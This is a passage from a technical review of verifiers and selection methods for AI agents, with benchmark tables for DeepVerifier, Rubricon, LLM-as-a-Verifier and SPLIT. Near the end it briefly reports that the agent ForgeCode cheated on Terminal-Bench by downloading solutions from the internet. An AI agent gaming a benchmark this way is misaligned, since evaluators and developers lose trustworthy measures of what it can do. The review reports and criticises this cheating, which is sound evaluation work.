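A developer also could not know in advance which round would be best. It was the fourth on GAIA but the second on XBench-DeepSearch, where accuracy fell from 47% to 41% one round later and then recovered to 45%. The accuracy after ten rounds is therefore a fairer measure than the peak. Scores on XBench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp are all whole numbers, which suggests that each used about 100 questions and that the final gains amount to three or four questions.

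None of these experiments tests independent attempts with the same compute. Wan and colleagues argue that DeepVerifier has a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than best-of-n, because it checks answers with a few narrow questions instead of repeating the task. But each rejection leads to another attempt, so ten rounds of feedback can require eleven attempts plus the checks between them. GAIA's answers are short enough that matching ones can be counted, so a majority vote over eleven independent attempts would be an obvious alternative. Wan and colleagues expect independent attempts to repeat the same errors, but they do not measure how often this happens.

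The method might also help a stronger agent less. An agent that scores 5% on BrowseComp is far behind those of early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.8%. However, smaller models can benefit with suitable training. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,646 examples, including steps from checks that had reached the right verdict. An agent using this model gained 5.5 points on GAIA from ten rounds of feedback, versus 2.6 for a version trained without those examples.

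### Keeping every candidate until the end

An agent can avoid some regressions by keeping its earlier answers. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters that checks its own candidate answers as it searches. It can keep searching after it finds a candidate. At the end it compares all the candidates and submits one, so it can still choose a correct answer that failed an early check.

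The agent also restarts when a search goes badly, for example when it reaches its step limit. It keeps only the question and its basic instructions, so that early mistakes do not affect the next search. Zhu and colleagues tested restarts alone and then with verification. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp (200 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) |
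|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 61.2 | 75.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| With restarts | 61.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| With restarts and verification | 69.9 | 82.0 | 32.3 | 47.1 |

Restarts helped on the two BrowseComp sets but not on the other two. Verification added 8 to 10 points on all four. These gains are more consistent than DeepVerifier's, and the comparison with restarts partly controls for the benefit of trying again.

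The control is incomplete because adding verification also lets the agent continue after its first answer and collect more candidates. Every method had a limit of 600 tool calls, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how many each one used. An agent that stops at its first answer may use far fewer calls than one that keeps searching. Collecting the same candidates and submitting the most common one would help separate the value of checking from that of additional searching.

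Unlike DeepVerifier's main agent, Marco DeepResearch was trained partly on trajectories in which a separate verifier checked intermediate results and the agent corrected its mistakes. Adding these trajectories to the training data raised accuracy by an average of 2 points across four benchmarks, without any of the extra checking described above.

### Writing a rubric automatically

DeepVerifier applies one list of errors to every question. Having experts write a separate rubric for each task, like an olympiad marking scheme, is expensive. *Rubricon* uses language models to write a rubric and refine it by measuring how often better and worse example responses meet each criterion. Comparing better and worse responses addresses the weakness of a list based only on failures.

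The method starts with five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one. A language model drafts five rubrics, and a verifier judges every response three times on each criterion. For a criterion c, define

e(c) = (strong model's pass rate) − (weak model's pass rate)

If the strong model's responses pass 80% of the time and the weak model's 20%, e(c) is 0.6. A criterion that everything passes has a value of 0 and does not help to separate the responses. A negative value is a warning that the criterion may reward the wrong quality. The method keeps the draft with the highest average value, then looks for missing criteria in four ways:

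- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and covers any that the rubric omits.
- It writes deliberately bad responses, has a reviewer who cannot see the rubric find their defects, and adds criteria for defects the rubric misses.
- It writes a response intended to satisfy every criterion, then has a reviewer identify what is still missing.

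Finally, it removes criteria for which e(c) is below −0.10, along with any that a model judges a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by using it to rank eight new responses to the same task and comparing the ranking with one based on an expert's rubric. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average correlation over four benchmarks through one round of refinement.

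| Stage | Average number of criteria | Correlation with expert rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Criteria from other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Missing instructions | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Defects in bad responses | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Omissions in good responses | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removal of poor criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Looking for defects in bad responses gave the largest improvement, which somewhat indirectly supports Wan and colleagues' decision to build a rubric from errors. Choosing among five drafts helped very little for the checking it required. Checking eight responses against about 103 criteria across the drafts, with three verdicts per criterion for each response, takes almost 2,500 verifier calls per task, although the method reuses some of these verdicts later. This is a lot of compute if the rubric will check only one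 answer, but less of a problem if it will check thousands.

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. A correlation of 0.428 is still only moderate agreement, and corresponds to ordering roughly 65% of response pairs the same way as the expert's rubric, where chance would give 50%. On a separate set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the rubrics matched human preferences 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs with clearly different scores. The next-best method reached 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

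The choice of example responses could also introduce a bias. The strong model was GPT-5.1 and the weak one was Llama-3.1-8B, and their responses probably differ in style and length as well as quality. A criterion that rewards GPT-5.1's style would get a high e(c) even if experts did not care about that style. The researchers recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

### Judging research proposals without an answer key

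*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposed projects, so the benchmark uses researchers' preferences in place of correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about whether a technique would work.

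Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals for which one confident researcher had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. These pairs are comparatively clear cases, so experts agree less often on proposals in general.

Giving the models the researchers' scoring rubric raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but three other models gained only one to five points. More reasoning helped even less consistently. Of the five models, only Fable 5 improved in both formats. Between its lowest and highest effort settings, it rose from 48% to 60% in one format and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

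With so few pairs, 60% is weak evidence of ability. If all 19 models in the main comparison had guessed independently, the best score would have averaged about 60%. Fable 5's 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions is stronger evidence. Given its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question.

Baig and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to models favouring the proposal that answers the question more directly. The models focused on directness despite an instruction in the rubric not to. Removing the question from the prompt worked better, raising their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

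Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Fable 5, performed near chance despite being among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

The judges may have had too little time or information. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The models were in a similar position to DeepVerifier's judge when it could not gather evidence and had to assess claims from a written summary.

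Models do better at a related task when they can see experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the experimental compute, although the estimate covers only eight tasks and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so the contrast does not prove that the TASTE judges did worse because they lacked evidence. Letting the judges search for earlier work or run a small pilot experiment before choosing would test that directly.

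## Finer scores and separate criteria for coding agents

A coding agent's trajectory gives a verifier more evidence than a research proposal does, because it includes every command, output and error message. The verifier can read all of this without running any code. In July 2026, Kwok and colleagues presented LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method that uses a language model with no extra training to choose between trajectories. They call verification a separate scaling axis from training and generation, because the method becomes more accurate with more score levels, more passes and more criteria.

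Their main test is Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Across all the trajectories on the benchmark's public leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks had at least one success, so a perfect selector would have solved nearly all of them.

### A score between the whole numbers

An ordinary LLM judge that rates a trajectory from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to every possible score but outputs only the most likely one. Suppose it gives one trajectory an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. The judge outputs 5 for both, although the first has a higher expected score (4.8 versus 4.55).

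LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the expected score and averages it over several criteria and passes:

R = (1 / (C × K)) × (the sum of p(g) × φ(g) over all criteria, passes and score levels g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of passes for each criterion, and G is the number of score levels. The probability that the model assigns to level g on a given pass is p(g), and φ(g) is that level's numerical value. Most of the main experiments use G = 20, K = 8 and C = 3.

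Singhi and colleagues' trained verifier had already used a two-level version of this score, the probability of answering "Yes". Kwok and colleagues prompt the verifier to score two trajectories side by side, so each trajectory's score can depend on the other trajectory, although the formula doesn't show this.

In one task, query-optimize, the agent must make a slow database query faster without changing its output. Kwok and colleagues compared two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. In the failed attempt, the agent twice stopped the original query before it finished, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added for speed. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, and therefore which rows are among the first 500 that the query returns, so matching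 outputs on the copy did not prove that the two queries were equivalent on the real database.

The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably detected this flaw but treated it as minor, for example by describing the better attempt as "slightly cleaner". The table shows how the two attempts ranked in 100 evaluations.

| Scoring method | Correct one higher | Tie | Wrong one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, most likely score | 12 | 88 | 0 |
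| Five levels, expected score | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| 20 levels, expected score | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge never scored the wrong attempt higher, but it usually gave both attempts the same score. If a coin toss broke the ties, it would choose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 69% and 77% for the expected scores. Averaging eight independent passes would raise the ordinary judge's accuracy to about 82%, still with a coin toss for ties, and that of the 20-level expected score to about 98%, assuming its score differences follow a bell curve.

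The grades for this pair may not be reliable. In May, release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) listed query-optimize as a task whose instructions did not match its tests. The notes describe a conflict between two database languages, Spark SQL and PostgreSQL, but the prompt that Kwok and colleagues reproduce asks for SQLite, so it is unclear whether the defect affected these two attempts.

### What each form of scaling corrects

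Kwok and colleagues tested each form of scaling on 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench V2, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the verifier scores a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task.

| What increases | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score levels, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% | Rounding of the verifier's opinion |
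| Passes, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4–77.5% | Random variation between passes |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% | Neglect of part of the task |

These are differences of two to four points on a fairly small sample, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

A one-level scale could not rank anything, so the first row presumably starts from the single most likely score. Kwok and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score gap between correct and wrong trajectories divided by the gap's standard deviation. The ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that would raise accuracy by only about 0.7 points, from 78.1% to 78.8%, whereas the table shows a gain of 4.4 points.

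Ties probably explain much of the rest. A tie counts as an error because the correct trajectory has to score strictly higher. The ordinary judge's scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons with one pass and 5.5% with 16 passes, while the expected scores never tied.

A system can break ties at random, and another experiment by Kwok and colleagues lets us estimate how well this would work. Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so expected scores can't be computed for those models. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write out its reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, then gave the reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also read the two trajectories and supplied expected scores. The fourth column below adds half of the ties to GPT-5.5's accuracy, as random tie-breaking would on average.

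| Passes | GPT-5.5's own scores | Ties | Own scores plus a coin toss | Expected scores from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The coin does as well as the second model in every row. Finer scores can carry information, as they did on query-optimize, but here they beat whole-number scores only because they avoid ties.

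The same experiment suggests that a better checker helps more than additional checks. Gemini reached 80.1% in a single pass when it could read GPT-5.5's reasoning. On its own, it reached 77.5% with 16 passes and 78.3% with three criteria. Kwok and colleagues don't compare how much compute these options take, and a call to GPT-5.5 takes more than a call to a small model.

Averaging K repeated passes divides the variance of the noise by K but doesn't reduce a fixed bias, such as a tendency to give higher scores when the final message sounds confident. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from extra passes to shared biases on the harder examples.

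Noise can be a larger problem in other domains. In a test on 500 pairs of robot videos from RoboRewardBench, the verifier had to decide which robot made more progress. Eight passes raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.4%, and further passes added little. Reward models trained specifically on robotics data scored at most 81.4%.

Separate criteria address a different problem. Asked whether a long trajectory is correct, a verifier may base its answer on whatever stands out most. Kwok and colleagues split the question into three:

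- Specification: does the trajectory meet every requirement of the task?
- Output: does the final output have the expected format and content?
- Errors: are the logs and tool outputs free of signs of failure?

The average score reflects how low a poor score is, while BoN-MAV's binary votes on each aspect do not. A trajectory with scores of 18, 17 and 4 averages 13, so it ranks below one with three scores of 14, even though it scores higher on two of the three criteria.

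Using all three criteria beats using the best single one by 1.9 points but requires three times as many calls. Kwok and colleagues don't report a test of one criterion with three times as many passes, so some of the gain may come from averaging out noise. Guan and Du's experiment with varied and repeated prompts is better evidence on this point because it kept the number of calls equal.

### Choosing a winner without comparing every pair

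Comparing all pairs of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament.

It begins by placing the candidates in a circle in random order and comparing each one with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once as trajectory A and once as trajectory B, so any bias the verifier has towards one position cancels out on average. The k candidates with the best results become pivots. The verifier then compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The system submits the candidate with the best average result, even if every trajectory looks poor.

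A result is a probability, not a simple win or loss. The method rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and calculates

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

The largest possible difference is 1, so this value always lies between 27% and 73%. The curve is nearly straight over this range, so the tournament in effect averages the differences in score. The values can be used to rank candidates, but they are not realistic estimates of the chance that one is better than another.

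The three stages require at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For 20 candidates and three pivots, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74, well below 190. For five candidates and two pivots it is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, more than the ten needed to compare all pairs. The published algorithm skips pairs it has already compared in the circle, which lowers the counts to about 68 and to 8 or 9. The tournament therefore saves almost nothing with five candidates. With three, the circle already contains every pair.

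To test larger pools, Kwok and colleagues generated 20 trajectories for each Terminal-Bench task. They compared the tournament with V1, a pairwise self-checking method from Singh and colleagues. The numbers of comparisons per task below assume that the published totals cover 69 tasks, because 20 trajectories form 190 pairs and 69 × 190 almost exactly equals the published total for all pairs.

| Method | Comparisons per task | Tasks solved |
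|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 20 | 64.6% |
| Tournament, one pivot | 37 | 65.8% |
| V1, medium budget | 61 | 65.6% |
| Tournament, three pivots | 68 | 66.2% |
| Tournament, nine pivots | 140 | 67.1% |
| V1, largest budget | 142 | 65.5% |
| All pairs | 190 | 67.4% |

The first 20 comparisons add 12 points, and the next 170 add fewer than three. The choice of method also makes little difference. At around 65 comparisons, the tournament leads V1 by only about half a task (one task is 1.1 points).

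### How much of the available gain the verifier recovers

On the main benchmarks, Kwok and colleagues compared the verifier's choices with those of an oracle, a perfect selector whose score equals the pool's coverage. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at every task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

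| Benchmark | Average attempt | Verifier's choice | Oracle | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 3.4 of 9.0 points (38%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 2.1 of 8.3 points (25%) |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is three tasks, from an average of 74 to 77. A perfect selector would have solved 82. Chance could produce a gain this large. Picking one of the five attempts at random for each task would solve 77 or more tasks roughly 3% to 16% of the time, depending on how many tasks the failed attempts are spread across.

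On SWE-bench Verified, the average attempt is an easy baseline to beat because the three models are not equally good. Always submitting Opus 4.5's patch would resolve 76.8% of the issues with no verifier and a third as many attempts. Using the verifier improves on that by 1.4 percentage points, or seven issues, which is 18% of the available gain.

The method also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on MedAgentBench from 70.2% to 73.3%, again with five attempts per task. In this benchmark, agents look up and use patient information in simulated health records. The method produced modest gains on all three benchmarks.

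Two further tests on Terminal-Bench used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With Terminus-Kira, choosing among five attempts by Opus 4.6 reached 79.4%, compared with 74.7% for a single attempt. With Terminus-2, choosing among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex reached 71.2%. The published baselines for Terminus-2 are single attempts by Opus 4.6 (62.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5%), so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from that of using a different generator.

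Selection helped more when the generator was less consistent. On SWE-bench Lite, it raised the share of issues resolved from 23.5% to 33.0%. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. With a larger verification budget, V1 scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Lite, 86.0% on AIME and 73.3% on HMMT. A majority-vote baseline would make the mathematics results more informative.

### Hundreds of checks for each task

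With three criteria and eight passes, each comparison takes 24 verifier calls. The three candidates for a software issue require three comparisons, or 72 calls. Five candidates require 192 to 216 calls with two pivots and 240 if the system compares every pair. With 20 candidates and three pivots, the system makes about 1,630 calls.

Each call also reads two full trajectories. If a trajectory were 50,000 tokens long, 216 calls would read about 22 million tokens, while the five trajectories contain 250,000. The cost ratio is much smaller than the token ratio, because an agent rereads its own record at every step and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model. Caching can reduce the cost further by letting the eight passes reuse a processed prompt. Even so, the checking is a substantial expense.

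Kwok and colleagues' budget comparisons are all between verifiers, so they don't show what the same compute would achieve if used for generation, for example through a longer attempt or a stronger model.

A better scaffold can raise scores as much as the verifier does. The Terminal-Bench team measured GPT-5.5 at 78.2% with Terminus 2 and 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI on the leaderboard for version 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark. That 5.2-point difference is larger than the 3.4 points the verifier added, and it requires no verifier calls. Each of these leaderboard scores has a margin of error of more than two points.

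A verifier can also choose between actions during a run, before the agent spends compute on a full attempt. Kwok and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at each step and let the verifier select one. On TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, success rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, with a different model, the same increases in proposals raised success from 49.8% to 51.4% and then 54.3%.

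Stopping a failing run early would save generation compute. Kwok and colleagues suggest using the verifier's score as a measure of progress, since it tends to rise as a successful agent works. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.848 in successful runs and 0.769 in failed ones, so a steadily rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed. The level of the score may be more useful. In one example, the failed run's score stayed low while the successful run's score climbed.

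### Errors in the benchmarks

Some of the gap between the verifier and a perfect score comes from defects in the benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, barely changed their ranking, and left no task unsolved. Some of the seven tasks that GPT-5.5 failed on all five attempts may therefore have had faulty tests or instructions, which no verifier could have overcome.

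The 98.9% coverage of the pooled leaderboard may also be too high. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases of cheating, including the agent ForgeCode, which downloaded solutions from the internet in multiple trials. A trajectory that succeeds by cheating adds to coverage without showing that a model could solve the task.

An earlier version of the verifier study, from April 2026, also used ForgeCode as its scaffold. In it, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that selection raised Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 86.4%. The July version uses a scaffold called Capy for its main result. The April trajectories may not have contained copied solutions, but the cheating makes the July result safer to rely on.

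SWE-bench Verified has more serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had serious flaws, such as tests that require a function name not given in the issue. Kwok and colleagues' three models together left 78 problems unsolved. The two sets may differ, but the oracle's 84.4% may be close to the most that an honest solver could achieve.

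Faulty tests also make the verifier's choices harder to judge. If the verifier picks a patch that fixes the issue but uses a different function name from the one the tests expect, the benchmark counts the choice as a mistake. Models that have seen the original fix have an advantage on such problems. OpenAI found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the three generators in the experiment, could reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

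Single attempts by newer models have since matched the verifier's result on Terminal-Bench. In September 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4%, with a margin of 1.8 points. The corrected tasks in version 2.1 are probably easier to pass than those in version 2.0, so this score is not strictly comparable with the verifier's 86.5%.

The benchmark's developers have moved on to harder tasks. When they released Terminal-Bench 3.0, the best model solved about 34% of its 74 tasks. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. For version 4.0, the developers removed tasks that the latest models always solved and fixed 19 others.

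A selector has more to gain on these tasks. In Buvanesh and colleagues' results for version 4, the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among five is wider than GPT-5.5's 9.0 points on V2. Closing 38% of the version 4 gap would add about 5 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 8 to Fable 5.1's. A verifier as small as Gemini 2.5 Flash might close less of it, because stronger generators' errors are harder to detect.

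## Choosing the split between samples and checks from a trial run

Kwok and colleagues gave their verifier a fixed number of attempts to choose from. A developer must also decide how many attempts to generate, which models to use, and how often to check each attempt. The best plan depends on the tasks, the generators and the verifier's mistakes, and a trial run can measure all three.

An experiment by Stroebl and colleagues shows how much a verifier's mistakes matter. They had models write programs for HumanEval, used the benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Because wrong programs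 like this one passed, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

Stroebl and colleagues use a mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results to explain why extra attempts can do harm when wrong programs carry a penalty. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, and the generator solves them on 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first program that passes. The table gives the share of all problems for which each attempt leads to a submission.

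| Attempt | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

By the third attempt, 97% of the remaining problems are hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong than right. The system should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one if it does twice as much harm. In the actual experiment, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models.

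### From a trial to a plan

Iyengar presents a planning method called SPLIT, which starts with a trial on tasks with known answers. The generators write 8 to 64 candidates for each task, and the verifier judges them. From the results, SPLIT estimates:

- how much each generator's solve rate varies between tasks
- how often different generators fail on the same tasks
- the verifier's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates
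- how often repeated checks of the same candidate give the same verdict

SPLIT then compares the plans that fit the budget. Suppose the budget is 64 units per task, generating a candidate takes one unit, and each check takes one unit. The budget covers 32 candidates with one check each, 16 with three checks, 10 with five or 6 with nine. SPLIT predicts the success rate of each plan and picks the plan with the highest rate.

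With one generator, the prediction uses the formula behind the precision ceiling, averaged over the solve rates found in the trial. The general version also covers candidates from several generators. If generator m contributes n_m candidates, the chance of success on a task is the average, over all u between 0 and 1, of

(the sum over generators m of) n_m × a_m × (1 − s_m × u)^(n_m − 1) × (the product of (1 − s_l × u)^(n_l) over the other generators l)

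As before, a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it. The formula comes from choosing at random among accepted candidates by giving every candidate a random number between 0 and 1 and submitting the accepted one with the lowest number. A correct, accepted candidate with number u is submitted if no other accepted candidate has a lower number. Each other candidate has probability s × u of being accepted with a lower number, and so probability 1 − s × u of not preventing the submission. With one candidate from each of two generators, the chance of submitting a correct candidate is a_1 × (1 − s_2/2) + a_2 × (1 − s_1/2), because when both are accepted, each is submitted half the time.

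Mixing generators helps when one can solve tasks that the other keeps failing. Suppose model A solves one task on 90% of attempts and another on 5%, while model B solves the first on 30% and the second on 20%. With a perfect verifier, four attempts by A solve 59% of tasks like these on average, and four by B solve 68%. One attempt by A and three by B solve 74%. If B also solved the second task on only 5% of attempts, no mix would beat using A alone.

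Real generators tend to fail on the same tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B both fail on more than 95% of attempts at the same 38 of 128 MATH problems. If their failures were independent, the best mix of the two would gain about 5 percentage points. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points, and SPLIT had predicted 2.4.

### Any accepted answer or the highest score

A verifier's acceptance rates are not enough to predict success when the system submits the candidate with the highest score. Suppose two verifiers score answers as high, medium or low, in these proportions:

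| Score | Correct answers, either verifier | Wrong answers, first verifier | Wrong answers, second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 15% |
| Medium | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 80% |

If the system accepts medium and high scores, both verifiers accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. When 30% of candidates are correct, choosing any accepted candidate has a precision ceiling of 66% with either verifier. If the system instead submits a top-scoring candidate and breaks ties at random, the ceiling is 91% with the first verifier and 59% with the second, because the second gives high scores to many more wrong answers. With four candidates, this method succeeds 65% of the time with the first verifier and 56% with the second, while choosing any accepted candidate succeeds 58% of the time with either.

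The better rule also differs between benchmarks. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, while an answer chosen from those that LLM judges accepted was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, and an answer chosen from those that passed a single judge call was right 46% to 49% of the time.

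### When a majority of checks lowers precision

To find out when a majority vote over repeated checks lowers precision, let T_k be the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong answers it accepts. If p is the chance that a candidate is correct, the precision ceiling is

p × T_k / (p × T_k + (1 − p) × F_k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (F_k / T_k))

The ceiling falls when F_k / T_k rises. The majority of k calls therefore has a lower ceiling than a single call exactly when

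F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

The majority has to increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Iyengar gives an example of each case. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are deceptive and pass three checks in four, while the rest pass one in twenty. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because every deceptive answer now passes. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, the extra checks don't change how many correct answers are accepted. With 40% of candidates correct, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer passes 60% of its checks, the majority vote accepts all of them once there are enough checks, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers are accepted.

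Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using verdicts that the Weaver team had published from eight LLM judges. Each call goes to a randomly chosen judge, so an answer that six judges approve has a 75% chance of passing one call and a 95% chance of winning a majority of nine. For an answer that two judges approve, the chance falls from 25% to 5%. Extra calls therefore make a wrong answer more likely to pass if most judges approve it, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 are approved by at least six.

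| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| True acceptances | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Precision ceiling | fell on 61% of questions | rose on 86% of questions |
| Average ceiling | stayed at 72% | rose from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

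On MATH-500, the condition for a lower ceiling holds in the pooled data, but the two factors are so close that the extra calls make almost no difference. On GPQA, the gain grows from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

The trial can also overstate this gain. When SPLIT used the judges' average acceptance rates over all GPQA questions, it predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the real ones, because averaging ignores how acceptance rates vary with a question's difficulty. When SPLIT kept each trial question's own candidates and verdicts together, it predicted 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points.

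### What fixed rules lose

The GPQA gains were measured with a fixed number of candidates, so nine calls use far more compute than one. To compare the rules more fairly, Iyengar gave them equal budgets, ranging from 16 to 1,024 units per question, and counted each judge call as one generation. SPLIT's plans came from a trial on half of the questions, with 32 candidates each, and Iyengar tested the plans on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best plan in hindsight.

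| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, using each trial question's verdicts | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, with an estimated correlation between checks | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent checks | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Scaling rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One check per candidate ("generation only") | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per candidate ("maximum verification") | 1.69 | 3.84 |

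Planning the split gained little on MATH-500, where always using one check lost a tenth of a point. A developer who chose the same rule for GPQA from that result alone would have lost 2.58 points by missing the benefit of extra checks. Always using nine checks on GPQA lost even more, because at most budgets the additional candidates helped more than the last few checks.

Iyengar also tested the choice of generator. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, always using the strongest model lost 12.4 points and SPLIT lost 0.5. This gap overstates SPLIT's advantage. One attempt by the strongest model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, took about eight units, which exceeded the smallest budget, so the strongest-model rule submitted nothing there, while SPLIT drew three samples from the 8B model and solved 36% of problems. Any sensible developer would also have switched to the smaller model at that budget. On programming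 contest problems, with real tests as the verifier, the strongest-model rule lost 0.94 points and SPLIT lost 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

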